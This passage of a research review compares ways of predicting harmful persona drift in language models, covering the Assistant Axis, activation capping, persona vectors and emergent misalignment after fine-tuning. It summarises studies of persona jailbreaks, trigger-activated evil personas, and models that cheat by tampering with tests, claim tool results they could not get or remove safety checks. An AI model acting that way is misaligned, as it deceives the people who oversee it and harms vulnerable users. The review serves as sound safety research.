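| Debugging | 6 | 0 | 10 | +4 |

In the measured figures, each message seems to set the model's position on the Assistant Axis rather than nudge it from its previous position. If so, the same kind of message always produces the same position, and the size and direction of the change depend on what the previous message was. If nudges added up, the same kind of message would always produce the same change, and the position would depend on everything that came before.

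A low R² for the change is what one should expect from a model with no memory at all, provided that neighbouring messages in a conversation resemble each other. Let q be the share of the variation in position that the latest message explains, and ρ the correlation between the effects of one message and the next. If the rest of the variation is random from turn to turn, the latest message explains this share of the variation in change:

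q(1 − ρ)² / [2(1 − qρ)]

With q = 0.65, near the middle of the measured range of 0.53 to 0.77, and ρ = 0.55, the result is 0.10, which matches the measured figure. Nobody has measured ρ for these conversations, but a moderate resemblance between successive messages is plausible.

The average curves can slope gently because the user's messages change gradually. Someone who begins with mild self-doubt and ends in despair sends messages that call for less and less assistant-like answers, so even a model that responded only to the latest message would still produce a falling curve. The model's replies also affect what the user writes next. A model that encourages a user's despair helps produce the next despairing message, so the conversation and the model can pull each other away from the assistant persona even if the model's position depends little on its earlier position.

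This makes drift less useful as an early warning. An operator who sees a normal reading at turn eight learns something about the response to message eight, but little about how the model will respond if message nine is of a different kind.

### What happens when researchers push the model

To test whether position on the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues steered the models along it. In the first experiment, they gave the models 50 roles near the assistant's end, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models typically took on the role while still calling themselves an AI. When steered away from the assistant, they stopped identifying as an AI. Qwen, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo, and as a debugger it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

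When pushed away from the assistant persona, Qwen took on human characters more often than nonhuman ones, Gemma did the reverse, and Llama took on both about equally. When pushed much harder, Llama and Gemma shifted into mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role. The far end of the axis therefore seems to correspond to a distinct style, an average of everything that isn't an assistant.

The experiment also complicates the premise that a model needs less steering to adopt a persona closer to its default. The lawyer is close to the assistant, yet the models generally did not adopt the lawyer persona until steering moved them away from the assistant end of the axis. This may be because an assistant can give legal information without adopting another persona. If so, closeness between two personas may mean that their work overlaps rather than that a model switches easily between them.

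The second steering experiment used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs, each with a system prompt and a question, from an existing set covering 44 kinds of harm. The system prompts told the model to be someone who would willingly help, such as a hacker or a violent extremist. With these prompts, the three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions alone.

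Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers significantly. Refusals rose slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was cast as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, it suggested property damage and cyberattacks without steering, but recommended a boycott with it. This fits Zhong and Li's finding, in smaller models, that the refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis. Steering along the axis seems to change the model's persona more than it triggers refusals.

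Steering away from the assistant increased harmful answers only slightly, and strong enough steering made the text incoherent. The effect may have been small partly because the jailbreaks already succeeded most of the time, which left little room for an increase. Every prompt also contained a harmful persona, so the experiment could not show whether steering away makes a model harmful on its own. The study gives good causal evidence that moving towards the assistant protects a model against this kind of attack, but much weaker evidence that moving away makes a model harmful.

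### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the assistant could make a model less capable, so Lu and colleagues designed a milder version, activation capping, that acts only when the projection falls below a set value. At each token, it replaces the activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5 and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to the axis unchanged. If the projection is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so the activation stays the same.

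To choose τ, the researchers tried four percentiles of the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant and most from other characters. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. They note that the average assistant response lies at about the same point. If ordinary answers scatter evenly around their average, roughly half of them would fall below τ, and the method would alter those too. That would be more interference than Anthropic suggests when it describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour alone.

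The best settings capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all past the middle of the model; capping a single layer was not enough. These settings reduced harmful answers to the 1,100 jailbreaks by nearly 60%, though the figure in Anthropic's summary is roughly 50%. The reduction is relative, so with a 60% reduction, a model that gave harmful answers to 80% of the jailbreaks would still give them to about 32%.

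Lu and colleagues checked for side effects with four standard tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. They included the emotional intelligence test because they suspected that holding a model close to the assistant would weaken its softer skills. Overall performance did not suffer, and some settings raised a few scores slightly. However, they chose the best setting by comparing many combinations of layers and caps on the same jailbreaks and tests, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

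Capping along the first principal component reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis did. The exact direction evidently matters, even though these two are fairly close. A cap of similar size along an unrelated direction would have helped show how much of the benefit comes from the axis and how much from disrupting the jailbreak in any way.

### When the projection recovers and the harm does not

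One of the study's example conversations shows that a model can comply with a harmful request even after its projection has returned to the assistant's normal range. The user's opening message told Qwen to play a broker who helps people trade on inside information. The projection dropped, and Qwen gave unethical information whenever the user asked for it. Questions about the character's past lowered the projection further. Requests for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor might do research, raised it, and after enough of these it returned to the assistant's range. When the user then made another harmful request, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs and complied in the other half.

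The return towards the assistant helped, since Qwen had complied consistently before, but it still gave harmful answers half the time after the reading had become normal. Lu and colleagues present the case as evidence that familiar requests draw the model back to its default persona, but it is also a warning about the measure. In the large test with 2,750 openings, a reading near the assistant usually meant that the role was harmless. Here a harmful role was performing a harmless task, and the projection could not be used to distinguish a crooked broker explaining research from an assistant doing the same.

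The harm may have come back for at least two reasons. The opening instruction was still in the conversation, and the model could draw on it through attention at any time. The new request may also have immediately moved the model away from its default persona again, which would be expected if the latest message largely determines the model's position. A reading taken after the previous answer could not have captured that move. One conversation is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

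When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with activation capping, the projection no longer dropped at the start. Qwen still accepted the role of broker, but it refused the harmful requests or steered the user towards lawful alternatives.

In the study's other examples, the models changed more slowly and without a jailbreak. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was developing a mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged at first but later told the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In two others, one with Qwen and one with Llama, the model encouraged an isolated user to depend on it and failed to respond properly when the user hinted at suicide. In each case, the projection onto the Assistant Axis was low by the time the model gave its worst replies. With capping, Qwen answered the first user with appropriate caution, and both models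 suggested that the isolated users seek contact with other people.

These replays are encouraging, but they cover only a handful of chosen conversations. Lu and colleagues also kept the user's messages fixed, so the capped model received messages written in reply to the uncapped model. A real user who got more careful answers might have calmed down or pushed harder.

### The axis before post-training

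Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis exists before a model is trained as an assistant. They took the answers that the post-trained Gemma had written in its various roles, ran them through the base version of the same model and computed the role vectors again. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the post-trained model, and the vectors for individual roles were nearly identical, with cosines above 0.99. Because both versions processed the same text, this shows that the base model already distinguishes the characters in the same way, but not that it would play them the same way.

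The Assistant Axis study also used the axis from post-trained models to steer two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Base models aren't trained to answer questions as an assistant, so the researchers gave them the beginning of a sentence, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions for each at every steering strength. Steering towards the assistant produced more speakers with supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious purpose. More speakers also described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful.

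Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant persona gets much of its character from helpful people in the training text, such as therapists, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. Surprisingly, therapy-like conversations move the post-trained models away from the assistant persona. One possible explanation is that the models stop sounding like a therapist in those conversations and start sounding like a companion, as they did with the isolated users.

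The base-model results raise a problem for using static distance as a measure of risk. If roles are arranged in nearly the same way before and after post-training, a large distance between the consultant and demon roles may mostly reflect how differently people write about consultants and demons. A developer could measure that distance in a model with no safety training. Post-training changes where the model starts among these roles and how firmly it stays there, but the distance between two role vectors doesn't measure either.

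### Limitations

All three main models are dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, and none was a frontier model when the study appeared. Only Qwen had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, and Lu and colleagues switched off its thinking mode. They recommend repeating the study on frontier models, reasoning models, and models with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token.

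The Assistant Axis study acknowledges that its 275 roles probably leave out some dimensions of persona and that its prompts did not always elicit a role well. People inspected the transcripts, but simulated users may still not behave like real ones, so the findings on drift need a study with human participants. Much of the scoring also relies on language models to judge vague qualities, such as whether an answer comes from the assistant or from someone else.

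A cap or monitor built in English may also work less well in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the English Assistant Axis with vectors for the assistant character in different languages. The cosine similarity was 0.725 for languages with plentiful training text and 0.604 for those with little.

The most important limitation of distance as a measure is that it assumes being the assistant corresponds to a straight line in activation space. Lu and colleagues think this assumption is likely flawed. A model may represent part of the assistant's character in a curved or more complicated way, and they think some of it is probably stored in the parameters without showing up in the activations. Two models could then have the same projections and the same distances between personas but behave differently under pressure.

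## The view that direction matters more than distance

The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon leads to more harm. A critic of distance can treat this pair as typical and argue that a model's risk depends on which persona it moves towards, and that we can learn little about the risk from distance alone.

The disagreement has a simple geometric form. Let δ be the move from the assistant's usual activation to the model's current one, and let u be a direction of length 1 that points towards a harmful trait. The part of the move that goes towards the trait is

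δ · u = ‖δ‖ cos θ

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move and θ is its angle to the harmful direction. A move of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 takes the model 1 unit towards the trait, while a move of length 3 with a cosine of 0.9 takes it 2.7 units. If harm depends on movement towards the trait, the shorter move is the more dangerous one.

A model can't have moved farther towards anything harmful than it has moved in total, so one that has barely moved must still be safe in this respect, while one that has moved a long way might not be. This would explain why Lu and colleagues found very little harm near the assistant's end of the Assistant Axis and widely varying amounts farther out. Strictly, this limit applies only to Euclidean distance, because projection onto the axis doesn't measure movement at right angles to it.

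Zhong and Li come close to directly testing whether direction matters more than size. They extracted vectors for eight traits in four opposing pairs, such as evil and nurturing or hostile and patient, and scaled the vectors to comparable lengths before steering two small models with them. Antisocial traits made the answers more hostile and prosocial traits made them more emotionally attuned, so a developer who knew only how strongly each model was steered could not have told the nurturing model from the evil one. Within each pair, the effects were roughly mirror images, although the researchers had extracted the two vectors separately.

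Most defenders of distance would accept this, but they can reply that researchers chose these pushes, and that a developer doesn't know in advance which way a user or a training set will push the model. Those who hold the direction view therefore need a way to find harmful directions and evidence that movement along them predicts harm.

### Measuring movement towards a trait

The standard tool is the persona vector, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. Despite the name, it represents a trait and not a whole character. To find a vector for evil, an automated pipeline starts from a short description of the trait and writes prompts that call for evil answers and prompts that call for the opposite. The model responds to both kinds, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

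v(evil) = h̄(evil responses) − h̄(non-evil responses)

When Chen and colleagues steered a model with this vector, it began to write about unethical acts. They also built vectors for sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), and steering with those produced the corresponding behaviors.

The vectors can provide a warning before the model writes anything. Chen and colleagues projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto a trait's vector, and the projection correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the response showed the trait. The prompts ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, and much of the correlation came from differences between these kinds of prompts. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the method would detect a subtle change in an ordinary conversation.

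Chen and colleagues fine-tuned some models on data that explicitly encouraged a trait and others on data that only contained mistakes. Training on wrong answers to school mathematics problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. They then projected each model's fine-tuning shift onto the trait vectors. The projections correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the matching trait after training. Projections onto the vectors for other traits had lower correlations, at 0.34 to 0.86.

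The gap between these ranges supports the view that direction matters more than distance, since the matching vector predicts best. But the upper end of the second range is surprisingly high. Harmful training seems to push a model towards several bad traits at once, so a fairly general measure could capture much of the same information.

Comparing these figures directly with the correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 between position on the Assistant Axis and harmful answers would be biased against the axis. Chen and colleagues predicted a trait with a vector made for that trait, in models that they had prompted or trained to vary in it. Lu and colleagues predicted compliance with harmful questions from a direction that they had not designed to detect harm. A fair comparison would project the same responses onto both the trait vector and the axis.

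Chen and colleagues also tried adding the evil vector to a model during training, which left the model less evil afterwards than it would otherwise have been. Their explanation is that the training data push the model in a particular direction, and if the researchers supply that movement themselves, the parameters no longer need to change to produce it. Adding the vector during training caused little or no loss of general ability, whereas subtracting it after training made the model less capable. The reduction in evil would be hard to explain if the data were pushing the model away from the assistant in no particular direction.

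Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, proposing that fine-tuning can give a model a character, meaning a lasting disposition that affects its answers on every subject. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Some models were trained on answers in the voice of an evil character, and others on answers that were merely incorrect.

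The evil answers produced much more misalignment than the incorrect ones, which produced almost none. However, the incorrect answers lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge, while the evil answers barely affected them. A knowledge test doesn't measure distance in activation space, but the result does suggest that a larger change to a model isn't necessarily a more harmful one. The result is also less surprising than it may sound, because the evil examples were openly malicious and the incorrect ones were not.

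In the Qwen model, projection onto the evil persona vector rose with the strength of the evil behaviour. It was high when a jailbreak that appealed to the evil character succeeded, and near normal when a plain harmful request failed. Su and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because they measured the projections without changing them.

Their most worrying models showed the evil character only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Without it, both the behaviour and the projection stayed near normal, so a developer who tested such a model without the trigger would have seen nothing wrong on the evil vector. Direction is limited as a safety measure because projection onto a harmful direction describes the persona that is active now, but not how easily another one could be activated. Static distance is at least meant to measure how easily that could happen.

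Fine-tuning can make a model much more likely to give harmful answers. When Su and colleagues framed harmful requests to suit the evil character, the original Llama and Qwen models gave usable harmful answers 1% and 0% of the time. After fine-tuning on the evil answers, the rates rose to 76% and 81%.

### Finding a harmful direction by comparing models

Finding a persona vector requires someone to name the trait first. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) instead took versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including training on insecure code, and looked for what had changed inside them.

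The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a dictionary. These directions are called features, and people can often work out what a feature represents by reading the text that activates it. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, of which up to 64 could be active at any token. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the base model because they suspected that the important features form during pre-training.

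The search had several steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and calculate how much each feature's average activity has risen.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that rose most.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each one and see which make it misaligned.
4. Adjust the strength so that no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten features with the strongest effect.
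5. Read the text that activates those ten most strongly.

The feature with the most control over misalignment, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chats, it responds strongly to jailbreaks that ask the model to take on a rule-breaking character. It is more active on a random jailbreak of this kind than on a random jailbreak of another kind about 93% of the time.

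Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil villain. When asked for one wish, it wished for control over everyone's lives. When this steering was strong enough to cause misalignment, the answers were also sometimes incoherent or stopped abruptly. Suppressing the feature in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI's public summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), suppression almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but was less complete in the one trained on bad legal advice.

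This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers raised and lowered the feature and the behaviour changed with it. In related work, Soligo and colleagues found a single direction whose removal made several misaligned models behave better, even though the models had been trained differently.

The feature could also give an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixes of correct and incorrect examples. Misalignment appeared in their behavioural test when 25% of the health advice was incorrect, or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active with 5% incorrect examples, when the models scored 0% on the test. Across their main set of fine-tuned models, the increase in this feature's activity alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

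Wang and colleagues also plausibly explain why fine-tuning moves a model this way. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting the incorrect answers in every bad-advice dataset, and worse at predicting the answers in almost all of the correct-advice datasets. Because training rewards better prediction, fine-tuning on bad advice directly favors strengthening the toxic persona feature, which also strengthens the persona's other behaviors.

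Even "towards harm" is too coarse a description, because models can become harmful in different ways. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o more likely to recommend illegal acts but no more likely to get facts wrong, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice. A developer would miss these differences if they knew only that two models had moved equally far from the assistant persona, or only that both had become worse.

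Wang and colleagues found a reliable harmful direction in GPT-4o, but the same training data may not move another model along a similar one. Su and colleagues used incorrect advice from Wang and colleagues' datasets and saw almost no misalignment in their smaller models. The two groups used different models, judges and training settings, any of which might explain the difference.

### Refusals can collapse near the assistant

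Zhong and Li's main experiment shows how a model could become unsafe with little sign of it on the Assistant Axis. They tested both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 313 harmful requests, first normally and then with a strengthened compliant persona, one that gives users whatever they ask for. The refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen.

These figures overstate the rise in harm, because many of the new answers were useless. With the compliant persona, 42.2% of Llama's answers complied with the request and 56.2% were incoherent. Qwen's compliance rose from 5.1% to 30.0%. Two automated judges also gave different results for Llama. One classed 41.9% of its answers as unsafe, but the other put the rate of successful harmful answers at only 7%.

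Zhong and Li measured the cosines between the three directions at one of the later layers. Random directions had cosines between -0.045 and 0.045 with each of the three.

| Pair of directions | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | +0.100 | +0.127 |
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |

Compliance and refusal are largely separate directions that interact, though they are somewhat more opposed in Qwen than in Llama. If the compliant persona worked by cancelling the refusal direction, the values in the first row should be close to −1, and they are not.

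The second row matters most for distance. Its value is small but positive, so moving Llama 10 units towards the compliant persona raises its projection onto the Assistant Axis by 1 unit. A monitor on the axis would show the model moving very slightly towards the assistant as it stopped refusing. This makes some sense, because developers train assistants to be obedient, among other things, and an assistant that will do anything is still recognisably an assistant even though it is dangerous.

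The calculation covers only the immediate effect of the push. Zhong and Li didn't report where the models' answers ended up on the axis, and later layers could have moved them. They also built their Assistant Axis from prompts that bring out or disrupt the default assistant, using activations from the last token of the prompt. Their axis may therefore differ from the one Lu and colleagues built from hundreds of role vectors.

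Further tests suggest that the compliant persona acts late in the model's processing. Strengthening the refusal signal in an earlier layer did not restore refusals, but strengthening it in later layers raised the refusal rate to 65.5% in Llama at best. The model may still detect requests it should refuse but fail to refuse them.

Zhong and Li also deleted the compliant direction, which restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, almost its normal level. They did this at the same layer where they had just added the direction, so the deletion largely undid the change. They treat this result as their best evidence, but deleting the direction two layers later is a better test. Llama's refusal rate then recovered to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% when they deleted a random direction at that layer. For Qwen, the corresponding rates were 75.7% and 32.3%. The study is a workshop paper on two small models,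 so it is more useful for showing that this can happen than for estimating how often it does.

The results support the premise that behaviour depends on the active persona, since even a well-trained refusal depended on it. They also suggest that projection onto the Assistant Axis is an incomplete measure of risk. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to Euclidean distance, which measures the full length of any move.

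The claim that a persona's geometry predicts its effect on refusal goes back to 2024 work by Ghandeharioun and colleagues on user personas, such as a selfish user. They worked mainly with Llama 2 13B, which answered 39% of 100 disguised requests, most of them harmful, without any intervention. The table shows the four traits for which they list cosines with the refusal vector, and how often the model answered when they made it treat the user as having less of each trait.

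| User trait | Cosine with refusal vector | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.88 | 53% |
| Power-seeking | 0.76 | 42% |
| Against AI | 0.75 | 40% |
| Unlawful | 0.74 | 48% |

The trait with the highest cosine had the largest effect, but the effects of the other three don't follow the order of their cosines. With only 100 requests, differences of a few points could be noise. More seriously, weakening the refusal vector, which has a cosine of 1 with itself, raised the rate only to 42%. If closeness to refusal explained the effect, no persona should have raised the rate further than that.

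Ghandeharioun and colleagues also offer a better explanation. When the model treated the user as less selfish, it gave more charitable accounts of the user's motives. For example, it explained a request for misinformation as a wish for a thought experiment to encourage critical thinking. The persona seems to change how the model interprets the purpose of a request, which a cosine with the refusal vector wouldn't measure.

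Some of the similarity may also come from the method. The researchers built every vector from yes-or-no questions and found that vectors built from "yes" answers resembled each other regardless of topic. They controlled for this by comparing only "yes" vectors, but the shared "yes" could still raise every cosine similarity. The early claim was a useful idea with little evidence behind it. Because it concerned the angle between two directions, it supports the direction view more than the distance view.

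### Harmful personas that nobody has named

The best reply to the direction view is that a trait vector can detect only a trait that someone has thought to extract, and even a careful developer with a long list of traits may leave one out. A vector for evil, for example, might not register the compliant persona, since a model can hand over dangerous information without malice. The method can also fail for a trait on the list, as it did for evil in gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the examples needed to extract the vector.

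The toxic persona feature doesn't fully account for some of the misbehavior Wang and colleagues found. They trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tasks by tampering with the tests. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more likely to claim results from tools it could not use, and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of its goal. The toxic persona feature became more active, but adding it to the original model didn't increase deception about tools. Adding a different feature, for one character deceiving another, did increase it. A developer who suppressed only the toxic persona might therefore not reduce the deception.

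In another set of experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers even though the toxic persona feature was barely active. These misaligned answers were milder and often nearly incoherent, and they may have a different cause. Still, anyone monitoring only that feature would have missed them.

Developers can use a general measure without knowing in advance which persona will appear. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks with activation capping along the Assistant Axis, even though they had no vector for any of the 44 kinds of harm or any of the characters in the jailbreaks.

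Moving away from the assistant persona also seems to matter in itself. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, repeats the search in the misaligned GPT-4o models but looks for features that became less active. The feature whose activity fell most responds to clear explanatory writing and to the marker that opens every assistant reply. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also staying below 1%. No other feature in this group worked as well.

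In the reverse experiment, however, many of the features that best restored good behaviour had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned when researchers suppressed them. The toxic persona and similar features worked in both directions. OpenAI concludes that misaligned personas drive the harm and assistant features protect against it. Lu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with jailbreaks, where steering towards the assistant greatly reduced harm but steering away increased it only slightly.

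If this is right, each side of the debate has identified part of the mechanism. Distance from the assistant indicates how much protection a model has lost, and direction indicates what is taking the assistant's place. A model playing a poet has lost some protection, but nothing harmful has replaced the assistant. OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing the default one. If so, a general measure of distance from the assistant should respond to harmful personas that nobody has named, though it would also respond to poets.

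Anyone who defends distance as a measure of risk still has to choose a general way to measure it, and each option has a drawback. Projection onto the Assistant Axis leaves out most of a move towards the compliant persona. Full Euclidean distance captures the whole move, but in live conversations much of it would reflect a change of subject. Measuring only along the dimensions on which personas differ removes much of that noise, but those dimensions come from a list of roles, so they could partly miss a persona unlike any of those roles.

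Supporters of the direction view can answer that comparing models finds harmful directions without a list. Wang and colleagues tested this by ranking features using only examples from the fine-tuning data, with no test for misalignment. The toxic persona ranked 58th out of 2.1 million features, and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100. A person reading the top 100 would probably have noticed them. But two of the ten features that most affected misalignment were outside the top 1,000, and the researchers don't know how well they could establish which features cause harm without a test for it.

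Someone must also recognise harmful features as harmful. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* has already influenced what later researchers look for. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks features in a similar way, then selects by hand, giving priority to jailbreaks, toxic content, manipulation and mocking sarcasm. This is sensible for studying a known problem, but it could miss a harmful persona that looks like none of these. Because the method compares a model before and after training, it can help explain a shift caused by fine-tuning but doesn't directly provide a way to monitor drift in a conversation.

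## The view that harm after fine-tuning follows the training data

Distance and direction both describe where a model is among its personas. A third view, which concerns only fine-tuning, is that a model trained on harmful examples becomes harmful mainly on prompts that resemble those examples. On this view, the distance to measure is between a prompt and the training data rather than between personas.

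If this view is right, static distance is the wrong quantity for predicting the effects of fine-tuning. The distance between a model's assistant persona and a dangerous persona before training is a single number, so it cannot predict how harm will differ between prompts or datasets. After training on insecure code, the model may answer one question maliciously and the next one normally, and training on bad medical advice would produce a different pattern.

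### Predicting harm before training

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned six chat models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original test for emergent misalignment has only eight questions, so they drew 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, and kept the 822 that a small model answered harmfully when told to be evil.

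For each combination, they then did the following:

1. Run the original model on the training prompts, record the activation at the last token of each prompt, and average these to get a centre, c.
2. Run the original model on each test prompt, record its activation x in the same way, and compute the cosine distance from x to c.
3. Fine-tune the model, let it answer the test prompts, and have GPT-5.4 score each answer from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil).
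4. Sort the test prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20, and correlate distance with the average score of each group.

Answers tended to be less harmful the farther a prompt was from the training data. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged −0.73 across the 12 combinations. In the original models it averaged −0.07, so the pattern appeared only after the harmful training.

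Both x and c come from prompts that the model has read but not yet answered, so neither is a persona. A small distance means only that a request resembles the training requests in the model's internal representation. The measure also needs a training set, so it can't be used to study jailbreaks or long conversations with a model that nobody has fine-tuned. But it could help a developer who is about to fine-tune a model choose which prompts to test afterwards.

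Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, partly support this view with other experiments on Qwen models. They could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how aligned the answers were after fine-tuning by using each question's activations from before fine-tuning. This shows that harm is partly predictable in advance, but it doesn't show that closeness to the training data is the reason, because the prediction did not use that distance.

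They tested closeness separately by measuring how much of a test prompt's activation lay along the main directions of the training prompts' activations. At a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similarly fine-tuning moved the activations of the test and training prompts, compared with 3% for random directions. The figure fell to 26% at the last layer, and to 25% at the middle layer when they averaged over all the prompt's tokens instead of using the last one. These figures describe only how activations moved, and a test prompt's activations can move with those of the training prompts without the model giving a harmful answer.

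### Why similar prompts would change together

There is a simple reason to expect closeness to matter, which Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, illustrate with a single linear layer. Such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and training changes W by some amount ΔW. For one training example with input h, a training step has the form ΔW = uhᵀ, where u is the change in output that the example calls for. The output for another prompt x then changes by

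ΔW x = u(h · x)

The new prompt gets the same change as the training prompt, scaled by how similar the two are. If all inputs have the same length, a prompt with a cosine of 0.9 to the training prompt changes three times as much as one with a cosine of 0.3. Real models have many layers and train for many steps, so this is an intuition rather than a proof.

Bakman and colleagues also manipulated this similarity directly. They trained four small models on acceptable advice, such as choosing farm animals by sex, and then asked them questions about equality between people. Misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%. In further runs, they made the training prompts less similar to the test questions by subtracting the test questions' average activation from the training prompts' activations during fine-tuning. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings, and the models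 still learned most of what the training data taught.

They distinguish this from emergent misalignment because the training data were harmless in their own setting and the harm stayed in one related domain. The experiment is good evidence that similarity between prompts can carry a behaviour from one subject to another. It is less clear whether the same mechanism is responsible when a model trained on code starts praising dictators.

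Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, look at closeness between features instead of prompts. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Suppose that training strengthens a feature f by an amount δ. The reading on another feature g, both of length 1, rises by

δ(f · g)

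A harmful feature with a cosine of 0.4 to the trained one would gain 0.4δ, even though no training example required it. In models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss families, Minegishi and colleagues found that features found in data that causes misalignment were closer to features of harmful behaviour than features found in other data. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. This worked much better than removing examples at random, and better than removing examples chosen by a language model.

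About two thirds of the misalignment remained, so closeness between features is at best part of the explanation. The result is also compatible with the persona view. The filter measures distance from a set of toxic features, and Wang and colleagues found that the most influential toxic feature in GPT-4o represented morally questionable characters. If the same is true in these models, the relevant distance is between the training data and a harmful persona.

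### Fine-tuned models compared with models told to be evil

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment differs from adopting an evil persona. To test this, they made the original versions of four models behave badly without fine-tuning, using either a system prompt telling them to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. They then correlated harm with distance from the insecure-code training data, as they had done for the fine-tuned versions. They used all 2,000 prompts rather than the subset of 822, because they had selected that subset with the help of an evil system prompt.

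| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Average correlation | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |
| Average harm score | 27.7 | 49.9 | 17.5 |

These results count against the simplest persona theory, that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with a villain who is equally bad on every subject. Unlike the prompted models, the fine-tuned models were consistently worse on questions similar to the training data.

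But the correlations for models told to be evil average −0.08 partly because Olmo's −0.66 and Gemma's +0.69 nearly cancel. Olmo's correlation is especially hard to explain on the data view, because this version of Olmo had never trained on the insecure code, yet its harmful answers followed closeness to that code at least as strongly as the fine-tuned version's did. Something else about the prompts must be responsible, and it could also account for part of the correlation in the fine-tuned Olmo.

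The comparison is also uneven because an instruction to be evil applies to whatever the user asks next, while insecure code shows bad behaviour in one kind of conversation. A closer comparison would put the insecure code in the prompt as examples, without changing the model's parameters. This seems feasible, since *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that 16 narrow examples in a prompt produced broadly misaligned answers 1% to 24% of the time, depending on the model and subject. If harm in that case also decreased as questions became less similar to the examples, that pattern would not distinguish fine-tuning from a change of persona.

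### Whether misaligned models share a direction

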